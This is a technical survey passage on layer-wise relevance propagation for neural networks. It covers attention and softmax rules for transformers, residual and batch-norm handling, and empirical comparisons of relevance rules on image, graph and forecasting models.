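A transformer represents a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a vector, or list of numbers. An attention layer computes a new vector for each position j as a weighted average of the token vectors:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i, where p_ij = exp(q_ij) / Σ_{i'} exp(q_i'j)

The second formula is the softmax, which turns the scores q_ij into weights that add up to 1. Each score is the product of a query computed from token j and a key computed from token i. A token therefore affects the result both through the vector it adds to the average and through the weights.

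Gradient×Input counts both effects. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance then changes by

2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

if the scores and tokens have a weighted average of zero. Cov_j is the covariance between scores and token vectors under the weights for position j. The network computes the scores from the same tokens, so this term is unlikely to vanish.

Their solution is to treat the weights p_ij as constants. The layer becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP-0 gives

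R_{i←j} = x_i p_ij / Σ_{i'} x_i' p_i'j · R_j

Like the product rule that gives everything to the signal, this rule gives all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys, and it conserves relevance. Implementing it takes a few calls to `detach`, which makes the library treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants. Gradient×Input on the modified network then gives the relevances.

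Ali and colleagues checked whether relevance was conserved in two transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With both rules, the input relevances summed to nearly the output score, and the remaining differences probably come from biases. With Gradient×Input, the sums for the digit network were almost anticorrelated with the output scores.

They also tested the rankings by adding tokens or graph nodes to an empty input, most relevant first, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher values are better.

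| Data | Gradient×Input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets tested. Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule, while the attention rule alone slightly lowered the result on IMDB and BACE. This fits the theory, since LayerNorm removes nearly all the relevance and attention only distorts it.

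These experiments kept the plain gradient in the other layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation functions between attention layers. Under Gradient×Input, a GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −1 passes on about −0.52 times its relevance. The identity rule passes the relevance on unchanged, because an activation function has only one input to receive it.

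### Sending relevance through the softmax

If the attention weights are constant, the explanation can't show why the network attended to a token. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules that send relevance through the weights to the queries and keys. In their notation, the attention weights are A, the vectors being averaged are V (the values), and the result is O = A · V, so that O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip. Each term is a product of two factors. The rule splits relevance among the terms as LRP-0 does, then gives half of each term's relevance to each factor:

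R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp) · R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp) · R(O_jp)

Apart from a small stabilizer, omitted here, these messages conserve relevance. The product of queries and keys follows the same pattern. Between the two products is the softmax, whose rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input. For a score z_i with attention weight a_i, it is

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_{i'} R(a_i'))

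Suppose a position attends to two tokens with values 4 and 1 and weights 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3.25, which is also its relevance. If the attention weights are treated as constants, the values receive relevance of 3 and 0.25. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the value and its attention weight, so the values receive 1.5 and 0.125, a total of 1.625, and the attention weights receive the same amounts.

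The scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0 would produce these weights. The softmax rule assigns the first score a relevance of 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.625) ≈ 0.31 and the second a relevance of 0. The other 1.32 units of relevance go to a bias term in the Taylor expansion, so they do not reach the input.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance. With N scores of zero, the softmax still returns weights of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't depend on the input, much like a bias. Ali and colleagues had argued for excluding such terms and conserving relevance strictly, but Achtibat and colleagues found that most variants that conserve it strictly can be numerically unstable. They accept rules without a bias term for matrix products and RMSNorm, where an input of zero gives an output of zero.

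Another weakness of the softmax rule is that adding the same constant to every score changes the relevances, even though the attention weights and the prediction stay the same. A bias on the keys can add such a constant. If the scores in the example are 11.10 and 10, the rule assigns them relevances of 3.12 and −2.81. The total is still 0.31, but the individual relevances have grown about tenfold.

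Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, which process images. They report that it identifies relevant inputs better than the alternatives they tested. For linear layers, they use LRP-ε in language models, where they see little noise, and LRP-γ in vision transformers, where the noise is pronounced.

### Comparing the attention rules with removal

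*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on BERT, a 12-layer language model. The researchers removed one token at a time, recorded the change in the output (the leave-one-out score), and correlated these scores with each method's relevances. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting from the least relevant and once from the most relevant. The difference between the two resulting curves measures how well a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

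| Method | SST: correlation | SST: difference | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Treating attention weights as constant matches the effects of removing one input at a time (leave-one-out) much better than AttnLRP's softmax rule does on SST, a set of film reviews, but hardly better on IMDB. In the ordered-removal tests, each method does better once. The correlation on SST is a strong argument against AttnLRP's rule only if leave-one-out is the right standard, and leave-one-out overcounts products in the same way as Gradient×Input. If g · s = 2, removing either factor lowers the output by 2, so the two effects add up to 4.

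You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule could fail. When all scores are near zero, attention is uniform by default, yet the rule may still spread relevance over the tokens. When scores are large but similar, attention is also nearly uniform, and the slopes at the actual input don't predict what happens if a score disappears. They applied the softmax rule in some layers but not others and found that skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. A composite could therefore use AttnLRP's rules in the early attention layers and treat attention weights as constant in the higher ones.

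### Later extensions for transformers

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers also encode each token's position. Many add a position vector to the token vector. LRP-0 divides the relevance of this sum between word and position. If the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, an explanation that reports only the words omits a quarter of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. Other models rotate the queries and keys to encode position. Position then affects only the attention weights, so it receives no relevance if LRP treats those weights as constants.

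Relevance can also be used to find circuits, the groups of components in a language model that perform a task. Researchers can replace a component's activation with its value for a different input and measure how the output changes, a method called patching. Doing this for every component is slow, so a common shortcut estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites RelP, which uses relevance patching to discover circuits. The modified gradient from LRP can replace the ordinary gradient in the shortcut, so the same decomposition rules apply to a difference between two inputs.

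*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies attention rules to forecasting transformers. It computes relevance as the input times a modified gradient, then averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples. This average measures how much the forecasts depend on an input, but not whether the input raises or lowers them.

DynamicLRP, the method from *Always Keep Your Promises*, has rules for basic operations, so a new type of attention layer needs no new rule if it combines operations that are already covered. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a removal test similar to the one on BERT, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. DynamicLRP imitated AttnLRP's settings and skipped the softmax, so the equal scores mainly confirm that the general program works. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.74 against 6.02 iterations per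 second) but used more graphics memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB).

*Always Keep Your Promises* also tested DynamicLRP on models that answer questions by marking a passage in a text. The token with the highest relevance was inside the correct answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. This is weaker evidence because a good explanation should identify the words the model used, and some of those may be outside the answer.

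### Max-pooling

The usual rule for a max-pooling neuron sends all its relevance to the largest input, and the alternative shares it among the inputs in proportion to their values. For inputs of 4 and 3 and a relevance of 4, the first rule gives 4 and 0, and the second gives about 2.29 and 1.71.

The winner-takes-all rule follows the derivative, but removing the larger input would lower the output only from 4 to 3, because the other input would take its place. The Shapley value accounts for this and gives 2.5 and 1.5, which is much closer to proportional sharing. Sharing also avoids the jump in relevance when two nearly equal inputs change order. But it makes the heatmap less precise, because it gives relevance to inputs whose exact values didn't matter.

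Binder and colleagues add an exponent to the contributions in LRP-ε, writing them as (x_i w_ij)^p. As p increases from 1, the rule moves from a proportional split towards winner-takes-all. With weights of 1 in the pooling window, the larger input receives 57% of the relevance for p = 1, 64% for p = 2 and 95% for p = 10.

### Conservation when connections skip a layer

When skip connections carry values past a layer, the layer totals no longer need to equal the output, even if every neuron conserves relevance. To see why, add a direct connection with weight 1 from x1 to the output of the small network:

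f = 2·h1 − h2 + x1 = 6 − 1 + 2 = 7

Under LRP-0, the output sends a relevance of 6 to h1, −1 to h2 and 2 directly to x1. The hidden relevances add up to 5 instead of 7 because the 2 sent to x1 bypasses the hidden layer. The inputs receive 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 and −2 − 3 = −5, which add up to the correct total of 7.

In such a network, we have to add up the messages that cross a cut. A cut divides the neurons into an upper group that contains the output and a lower group that contains all the inputs. If a neuron is in the upper group, every neuron it feeds must be there too. The messages from the upper group to the lower group then add up to f(x).

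The proof uses the same two sums as before. Together, the neurons in the upper group send out the sum of their relevances. All of them except the output received their relevance from within the group. Subtracting the total received from the total sent leaves the relevance of the output, which is the amount that crosses the cut.

If the upper group contains only the output, the crossing messages are 6, −1 and 2. If it also contains the hidden neurons, they are 8, −2, 2, −3 and the direct message of 2. Both sets add up to 7. A conservation check in a network with skip connections therefore has to include the messages that bypass a layer.

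Xiong and colleagues avoid this complication by rewriting the network. They copy the value on a skip connection into each layer it bypasses, so all connections run between neighbouring layers. In the example, the hidden layer gains a third neuron that holds the value of x1. This neuron's relevance is 2, and the hidden layer's total relevance is again 7.

Residual networks such as ResNet add the output of a block to the block's input, y = x + F(x). Transformers do the same around their attention layers. The sum needs its own rule because the two terms can have opposite signs, for example x = 5 and F(x) = −4.

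| Rule for the sum | x by the direct route | F(x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Shares by absolute value | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Full relevance to both branches | 1 | 1 | 2 |

LRP-0 preserves the signs but magnifies the relevance. DynamicLRP keeps the messages small by using the absolute values, but the block then receives positive relevance even though it lowers the result. Bach and colleagues had criticized such shares because they can't represent evidence against a prediction.

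Sending the full relevance to both branches is a programming error that compounds with depth. BERT has 12 layers with two residual sums each, so the total relevance would double 24 times, growing by a factor of about 17 million. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) extends LRP to residual networks with conservation as a stated aim.

Residual sums also complicate the order of the backward pass. DynamicLRP needs the values of x and F(x) before it can split the relevance, but the operation that stores x may itself be waiting for relevance from the block. DynamicLRP resolves this deadlock by searching ahead for the missing values before it sends any relevance down.

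### Rewriting the network

Copying values into extra neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, and under LRP-0 it leaves the input relevances unchanged too. Other rewritings change the relevance. A common case is batch normalization, which many image networks apply after a weighted sum. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean μ from the pre-activation, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned factor a and adds a learned constant d:

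y_j = a (z_j − μ) / σ + d

Since all four numbers are constants, we can merge this step into the weighted sum before it. Each weight becomes a · w_ij / σ, and the bias becomes a (b_j − μ) / σ + d.

Suppose h1 in the small network has a batch normalization y = 2(z + 1). Its pre-activation of 3 becomes 8, and we give the neuron a relevance of 8. If we treat the weighted sum and the normalization as separate steps, the weighted sum has contributions of 4 and −1, and the normalization has a contribution of 6 from z and a bias of 2. If we merge them, the contributions are 8 and −2, and the bias is 2.

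| Rule | Separate steps: x1, x2, bias | Merged: x1, x2, bias |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8, −2, 2 | 8, −2, 2 |
| z+ | 6, 0, 2 | 6.4, 0, 1.6 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 24, −12, 4 | 12.8, −8, 3.2 |

LRP-0 gives the same result for both versions because it equals Gradient×Input here, and the derivatives don't depend on how we write the function. Under the z+ rule, x2's negative contribution lowers z if the steps are separate, so the bias receives 2/8 of the relevance. If the steps are merged, the rule ignores x2 and the bias receives 2/10. Under LRP-αβ, the separate normalization step has only positive terms, so without a repair it doubles the total relevance from 8 to 16.

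Products have the same problem. You et al. give the example of x1 · x2 · x3 with values 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, the half-to-each rule assigns 12 to x3 and 6 each to x1 and x2. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The order of multiplication therefore determines which input seems most important. An equal split would give each factor 8, but a rule that handles only two factors at a time can't produce it.

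You et al. tested this on attention layers without a softmax, where the product of queries, keys and values is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. They built two versions of a digit classifier with identical weights, one for each order. The AttnLRP relevances of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation for both versions, but its correlation with the leave-one-out scores was −0.37. An explanation can therefore be independent of the implementation and still fail to predict what happens when an input is removed.

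To reduce such differences, researchers proposed canonization, which rewrites a network in a standard form before applying the rules. For image networks, this mainly means merging each batch normalization into the convolution before it. Merging is sensible because the z+ and LRP-αβ rules are then applied to the weights that connect the inputs to the normalized activation. Canonization works less well for transformers because LayerNorm computes its mean and standard deviation from each new input, so no fixed set of weights can replace it. You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as one operation with its own rule, but leave designing that rule to future work.

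## How much the choice of rule changes the explanation

In the small network, two rules disagreed about whether an input supports the output. To find out how much this matters in trained networks, researchers apply different rules to the same network and input, then score the explanations. The results depend on the rule, the network, and how the researchers define a good explanation.

### Measuring faithfulness and localization

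The correct relevance of a pixel in a photograph is unknown, so most tests check explanations indirectly. Samek, Arras and colleagues reason that if an explanation is faithful, disturbing the features it marks as relevant should harm the prediction. A removal test applies this idea by dividing the image into patches, summing the relevance in each, and removing the patches one by one, for example by blurring them, while recording the network's output.

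As in the token-removal test on BERT, one run starts with the most relevant patch and another with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves (ABPC). It is close to zero for a random ranking and negative for one worse than random.

The small network outputs 5 for the inputs (2, 1). We remove an input by setting it to zero. The output is −3 without x1, 8 without x2, and 0 with both removed. If x1 ranks first, removing the most relevant input first takes the output from 5 to −3 to 0, and removing the least relevant first takes it from 5 to 8 to 0. The area between the two curves is 5.5, with the share of removed inputs on the horizontal axis.

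Every rule worked through earlier except the flat rule ranks x1 above x2. They all have an ABPC of 5.5, although they give x2 relevances as different as −20, 0 and 1.25. ABPC depends only on the order of the patches, so it doesn't measure whether the values have the right size or even the right sign.

The method used to remove inputs also affects the result. A blurred or blackened patch may produce an image unlike any the network saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Higgs and colleagues consider this a serious problem in weather and climate models, where physical laws relate the inputs to one another and changing one variable alone can create an impossible state. They suggest changing coherent groups of variables instead, such as neighbouring points or fields that vary together.

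A localization test compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the absolute relevances inside the outline divided by the sum over the whole image. If an animal covers 58% of a picture, a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.58. The test assumes that the network recognizes the animal from the pixels inside the outline, which is often reasonable, but people also use LRP to check whether this is true.

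### Six rules on VGG-16

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* has the most detailed recent comparison of single rules. Gibaru and Nyiri explained VGG-16's predicted class for 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches by blurring them. To test localization, they used 200 photographs of cats and dogs with outlines of the animals.

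| Rule | Share of score left to biases | Share of negative relevance | ABPC | Relevance inside the animal | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.11 |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 0.16 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, repaired | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.26 |
| Activity-dependent weights | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 22 |
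| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 93 |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

All six rules conserve the score to within about a millionth of its value when the biases count as inputs. Conservation therefore doesn't distinguish a rule with an ABPC of 0.43 from one with an ABPC of 0.05.

LRP-0 scores only slightly higher than the random map. Its relevance alternates between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, so the values largely cancel when the test adds them up within a patch. Part of its poor score therefore comes from the use of patches. The localization test adds up absolute values, which avoids this cancellation, and LRP-0 scores higher on it than the Sinkhorn rule does (0.736 against 0.642), although its faithfulness score (ABPC) is only a sixth of the Sinkhorn rule's.

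When Gibaru and Nyiri compared the z+ rule and LRP-αβ photograph by photograph, the average difference in ABPC was 0.000, with an uncertainty of 0.003. Yet the explanations are quite different in ways the ABPC does not capture. Under LRP-αβ, a fifth of the relevance is negative, which indicates evidence against the predicted class, while z+ gives no negative relevance. LRP-αβ also assigns twice as large a share of the score to the biases and places more of its relevance inside the animal.

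The activity-dependent weights, inspired by Hebb's principle, use a neuron's relative activation to set α, the share of its relevance sent to the inputs that raise it. The rest goes to the inputs that lower it. In the small network, h2 has a third of the activation of h1, so it would send a third of its relevance to x2, which raises it, and two thirds to x1, which lowers it. Both messages have the same sign. This is an odd account of which input raised h2 and which lowered it, but on VGG-16 the rule is nearly as faithful as z+. ABPC depends only on the location of important patches, so a rule can do well while mixing up support and opposition.

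The plain Sinkhorn rule follows edges and textures, which matter in the lower layers. Its maps resemble those of z+, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but they are less faithful and only slightly better localized than the random map. They also take 22 seconds per image instead of a fraction of a second because of the repeated sweeps.

The version with negative contributions starts from the flow that z+ produces and adds the negative contributions at the same scale, which brings its ABPC to within 0.004 of that of z+. The gap is small but consistent, with an uncertainty of 0.001. Each explanation takes 93 seconds, and there is little reason to spend that long for this network and these measures.

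Four of the six rules in the table are Gibaru and Nyiri's own, counting their repair of LRP-αβ. They report the Sinkhorn rule's weak results openly, and none of their rules beats z+ on faithfulness here. A larger limitation is that the comparison leaves out LRP-ε, LRP-γ and all combinations of rules, so it doesn't show whether the settings most practitioners use would do better than these six.

They also note that ABPC rewards maps that cover the object, as does a related test in which they kept only the most relevant pixels and checked whether the network still recognized the class. With a smooth map that covers a whole dog, these tests remove or keep the dog in one piece, so that map may score better than one that correctly marks a few decisive edges. Every rule except LRP-0 also ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the runner-up, a problem that neither faithfulness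 nor localization measures reveal.

### A different network changes the ranking

Gibaru and Nyiri tested ConvNeXt-Tiny on the same 200 Imagenette photographs. Unlike VGG-16, this more recent image network has both positive and negative hidden values.

The ordinary z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the score at residual sums where both terms are negative. The repaired version avoids this loss. With LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1), by contrast, the absolute relevances at the inputs added up to 21 times the score in the median photograph, even with the repair.

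| Rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny | ABPC |
|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.063 |
| LRP-0 | 0.216 |
| z+, repaired | 0.216 |
| Activity-dependent weights | 0.249 |

The z+ rule and LRP-0 are level on ABPC here, whereas on VGG-16 z+ had eight times the ABPC of LRP-0. The activity-dependent weights, which were slightly behind z+ on VGG-16, now come first. When only the top 10% of pixels remained visible on a blurred background, the network still recognized the class in 47% of the photographs with these weights and in 41% with the repaired z+ rule.

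Gibaru and Nyiri then stopped dividing activations by the largest value in the layer, which can give a negative weight when activations are negative, and instead mapped the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. This raised the 47% to 53%, a gain as large as the one from replacing z+ with the activity-dependent rule. The result is encouraging for the new rule, but it comes from the rule's inventors and from one network and one set of photographs. It seems safer to conclude that a ranking of rules obtained on one architecture may not hold on another.

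### Different rules at different depths

Users usually assign different rules to different layers, a scheme called a composite. The 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon, Binder and colleagues recommends LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε in the middle layers, LRP-γ in the lower layers and a special rule for the pixels.

The argument for this order is that LRP-0 closely follows the function and its gradient. This helps over one or two layers, but over many layers the gradient becomes erratic, an effect known as shattered gradients, and the explanation becomes noisy. Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top of an image network.

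They find that LRP-ε works well in the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional layers. They explain this partly by deep Taylor decomposition, in which LRP-0 expands each neuron around the origin. That point is far from the actual input and can bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. LRP-ε corresponds to expanding around a point closer to the input, found by multiplying every input by

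δ = ε / (x_j + ε)

where x_j is the neuron's activation. For h1, with an activation of 3 and ε = 1, δ is 1/4 and the reference point is (0.5, 0.25) instead of (0, 0). The activation of h1 at that point is 0.75, a quarter of its actual value, and this is the quarter of its relevance that ε absorbs.

The lower convolutional layers are harder because many nonlinear layers lie above them. Samek, Arras and colleagues use rules that favour positive contributions for these layers, either LRP-γ or LRP-αβ. In their example of a rooster photograph, they apply LRP-ε to the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 to the convolutional layers, and the heatmap highlights the bird's head and comb. They use one of the input-layer rules, z^B or w², for the pixels.

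The order of the rules matters as well as the selection. Combining LRP-0 and z+ on the small network gives four possible explanations.

| Rule at the output | Rule at the hidden neurons | R_x1 | R_x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 10 | −5 |
| LRP-0 | z+ | 6 | −1 |
| z+ | LRP-0 | 6.67 | −1.67 |
| z+ | z+ | 5 | 0 |

The two mixed versions look similar, but x2's relevance is negative for different reasons. With LRP-0 at the output, h2 keeps its relevance of −1, and z+ passes it to x2, the input that activates h2. With z+ at the output, h2 receives no relevance, and x2's −1.67 comes from h1, which x2 suppresses. So a composite with LRP-0 at the top can still show evidence against the output, even if every layer below uses z+, while one with z+ at the top discards the hidden neurons that oppose the output.

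For several years, the case for composites rested mostly on how the heatmaps looked. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested composites quantitatively on image classifiers and found that choosing rules by layer improved both the localization of objects and the separation between classes. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) searched over settings for each network and selected them by scoring the explanations on several measures.

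Later work still uses composites of rules, but not always the same one. The composite that Xiong and colleagues used for VGG-16 differs from the 2019 one, and Achtibat and colleagues chose different rules for language and vision transformers. Each choice is reasonable for its own network, but new composites have appeared faster than tests that compare them on equal terms.

### Graph networks with planted signals

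With data other than photographs, researchers can sometimes construct examples for which they know the right answer. Higgins and colleagues planted four kinds of signal in artificial gene networks. A hub is a central gene that drives its neighbours, a pathway is a group of genes that are active together, a cascade is a hierarchy in which activity increases from the root to the leaves, and a needle is a single decisive gene. They trained graph neural networks to detect each signal and compared four LRP rules.

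| Result | LRP-ε and LRP-γ | LRP-αβ and z+ |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, pathway and cascade: top-ranked gene is a true one | 100% | about 60–64% |
| Hub, pathway and cascade: relevance on true genes | about 93–98% | about 55–67% |

This is nearly the reverse of the result on VGG-16, where z+ did far better than LRP-0, the rule most similar to LRP-ε. Depth may explain part of the difference. If these graph networks are shallow, the gradient is unlikely to have become erratic, so a rule that follows it closely loses nothing. The inputs may also matter, since gene activity here can be negative, whereas most layers of VGG-16 receive only zero or positive values. Higgins and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

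No rule did well on the needle task. The decisive gene came first in only 27–33% of cases and received 17–23% of the relevance. But the network was right only about 80% of the time on this task, while it was perfect on the others. In a separate comparison of LRP with saliency, where the needle network made no errors, LRP-ε ranked the decisive gene first in 70% of cases. When a network hasn't fully learned the planted signal, an explanation that spreads relevance over other genes may be describing the network correctly, so results on a test with a known answer depend on both the rule and the network.

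### Forecasts of a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues derived reference explanations from physics. The three equations of the Lorenz-63 system determine exactly how each forecast variable responds to a small change in each starting value, which gives nine derivatives at every point. To get a reference for contributions instead of sensitivities, they multiplied each derivative by the corresponding starting value, as Gradient×Input does with a network's derivatives.

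Their network has three hidden layers and forecasts the system a quarter of a time unit ahead. They explained it with LRP-ε (ε = 0.1) at every layer. They then replaced the rule in the penultimate layer alone, once with LRP-γ and once with the z+ rule.

Changing the rule in that one layer changed the explanations. Across 500 points, the explanations from LRP-ε and LRP-γ had a correlation of 0.95 with Gradient×Input. With z+ in the penultimate layer, the correlation was 0.68, and it fell to 0.50 when Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs. The comparison with physics gave a similar result. For the other methods, the sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, but the researchers had to exclude the z+ version from this range.

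The z+ version also gave more weight to states in which the third variable is low and less to those in which it is high, because the z+ rule favours inputs that push the forecast upward. Higgs and colleagues object to this preference in weather and climate models, where the outcome depends on a balance of opposing processes such as heating and cooling. They accept that the rule could suit a narrower question, such as which inputs drive a heatwave.

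However, the reference has the form of Gradient×Input, and LRP-0 is equivalent to Gradient×Input on a ReLU network of this kind. A rule designed to differ from that formula would disagree with the reference even if the network had learned the equations perfectly. The low agreement of z+ shows that it measures something different from the reference, and the user still has to decide which quantity to measure.

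A mismatch between the explanation and the physics can also come from the network. The forecasts were almost perfect (R² of 0.9999), but the explanations agreed least with the physics in the calm regions of the system. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it depends on its inputs in the wrong way. In the unstable regions, the forecasts were slightly worse but the explanations agreed better. Judging a rule by its agreement with the physics would therefore penalize it for revealing a flaw in the network.

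### Choosing a rule by its score

Several rules, most with a free parameter, can be assigned across many layers, so there are thousands of possible composites. The highest ABPC among many composites is weaker evidence of a faithful explanation than the same ABPC from a composite chosen in advance, because the best of many candidates will score well partly by chance.

Testing the chosen rule on new images guards against a rule that scored well by chance, but the test is still circular because it uses the same measure as the search. If ABPC gives higher scores to smooth maps that cover the object, the search will find a rule that produces them, and that rule will also score well on new images. Blurring patches in both the search and the test also hides whether the rule's score depends on blurring. A more convincing test would use a different kind of evidence, such as a planted signal, or at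 least a different way of removing pixels.

Choosing a rule by its localization score can be even more misleading. Suppose a network recognizes dogs partly by the grass behind them. A faithful heatmap would place some relevance on the grass, which would lower its localization score. A developer who chose the rule with the highest score to check whether the network relies on the background would have selected against rules that reveal this reliance. Localization is a more sensible measure on data where the background can't help the network.

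Higgs and colleagues avoid one form of circularity by computing their references from the system's equations, without using the trained network. A smoothed version of the network's own gradient would have favoured the methods most like it, though it would have been easier to obtain. Their approach works only for systems whose equations are known.

Higgins and colleagues chose LRP-ε on artificial data before they applied it to breast cancer, which kept the selection separate from the application. LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients were practically tied on the artificial hubs, pathways and cascades, but this didn't predict how they would behave on the real data. There, Integrated Gradients concentrated attribution around four known cancer genes by a factor of 4.4 to 11.2, and LRP-ε by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9. The larger factor isn't necessarily better, because no one knows the true answer for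 the real network.

### What to report with a heatmap

The phrase "we used LRP" isn't enough to reproduce or judge an explanation, because so much depends on how LRP was applied. A reader needs to know the rule for each layer, its parameters, the sign convention for α and β, the output neuron, and any rewriting of the network beforehand. The reader also needs the share of the score that went to biases and stabilizers, because the heatmap alone doesn't show whether it accounts for 8% of the score, as with LRP-0 on VGG-16, or 84%.

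If the user selected the rule by a score, the report should identify the score, the number of alternatives and the images used for the selection. For a removal test, it should also give the patch size and what replaced the removed pixels. It should estimate the uncertainty of small differences, since a gap of 0.003 between two rules on 200 photographs may be due to chance.

The most useful addition to an analysis is probably a second rule. In their study of cats and dogs, Gibaru and Nyiri analyzed VGG-16 with both z+ and activity-dependent weights. Relevance per unit area was 2.5 times as high in the head as in the body under z+, and 2.1 times as high under the other rule. The head accounted for 42% of the score under both. But half of the head's relevance was spread over 24 channels of the last convolutional layer under z+ and 31 under the other rule. In an earlier layer, the counts were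 65 and 87. Both rules therefore support the finding that the network relies more on heads than on bodies, but the number of channels involved depends on the rule.

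## Whether the explanation depends on the class being explained

If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, we would expect the heatmap for an image network's "zebra" score to highlight the zebra and the heatmap for its "elephant" score to highlight the elephant. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested this on VGG-16 with the z^B rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the layers above. Both heatmaps highlighted both animals. They found the same problem on AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The maps for a network's top three classes were almost identical, and a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred looked much the same.

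A relevance map that is the same for every class can't show why the network preferred one class to another, even if it conserves relevance and does well in removal tests. This is a serious objection to rules that credit only positive contributions.

### How the class gets lost

The shares below the output layer depend on the weights and activations, not on the class. The choice of class therefore directly affects only how much relevance each neuron in the top hidden layer receives. LRP then multiplies these relevances by a matrix of shares at each layer below. Under the z+ rule, the shares are never negative and each column adds up to 1.

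Suppose every layer has two neurons and the columns of the matrix are always (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Two classes that depend on entirely different neurons start with relevances (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
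| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The difference after n layers is 0.3^n, and both lists approach (4/7, 3/7), about (0.57, 0.43). They converge because each layer takes a weighted average of the two columns, which always lies between them. Whatever the starting point, the first neuron must have between 0.4 and 0.7 of the relevance after one layer, and between 0.52 and 0.61 after two.

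The product of the five matrices has columns (0.5725, 0.4275) and (0.5700, 0.4300), which are nearly proportional. If they were exactly proportional, the matrix would have rank one, and multiplying it by any list of relevances would give a multiple of the same vector. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one if the individual matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

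The small network is an example of the orthogonal case. Under the z+ rule, h1 sends all its relevance to x1 and h2 sends all its relevance to x2, so their columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their relevance does not mix. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, most neurons share some inputs, so their columns overlap. Mixing is slower in convolutional layers because neurons connected to distant patches share no inputs.

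Negative shares remove the guarantee that differences shrink. The LRP-0 columns for h1 and h2 are (4/3, −1/3) and (−2, 3), so one layer increases the difference between the two starting points from 1 to 10/3.

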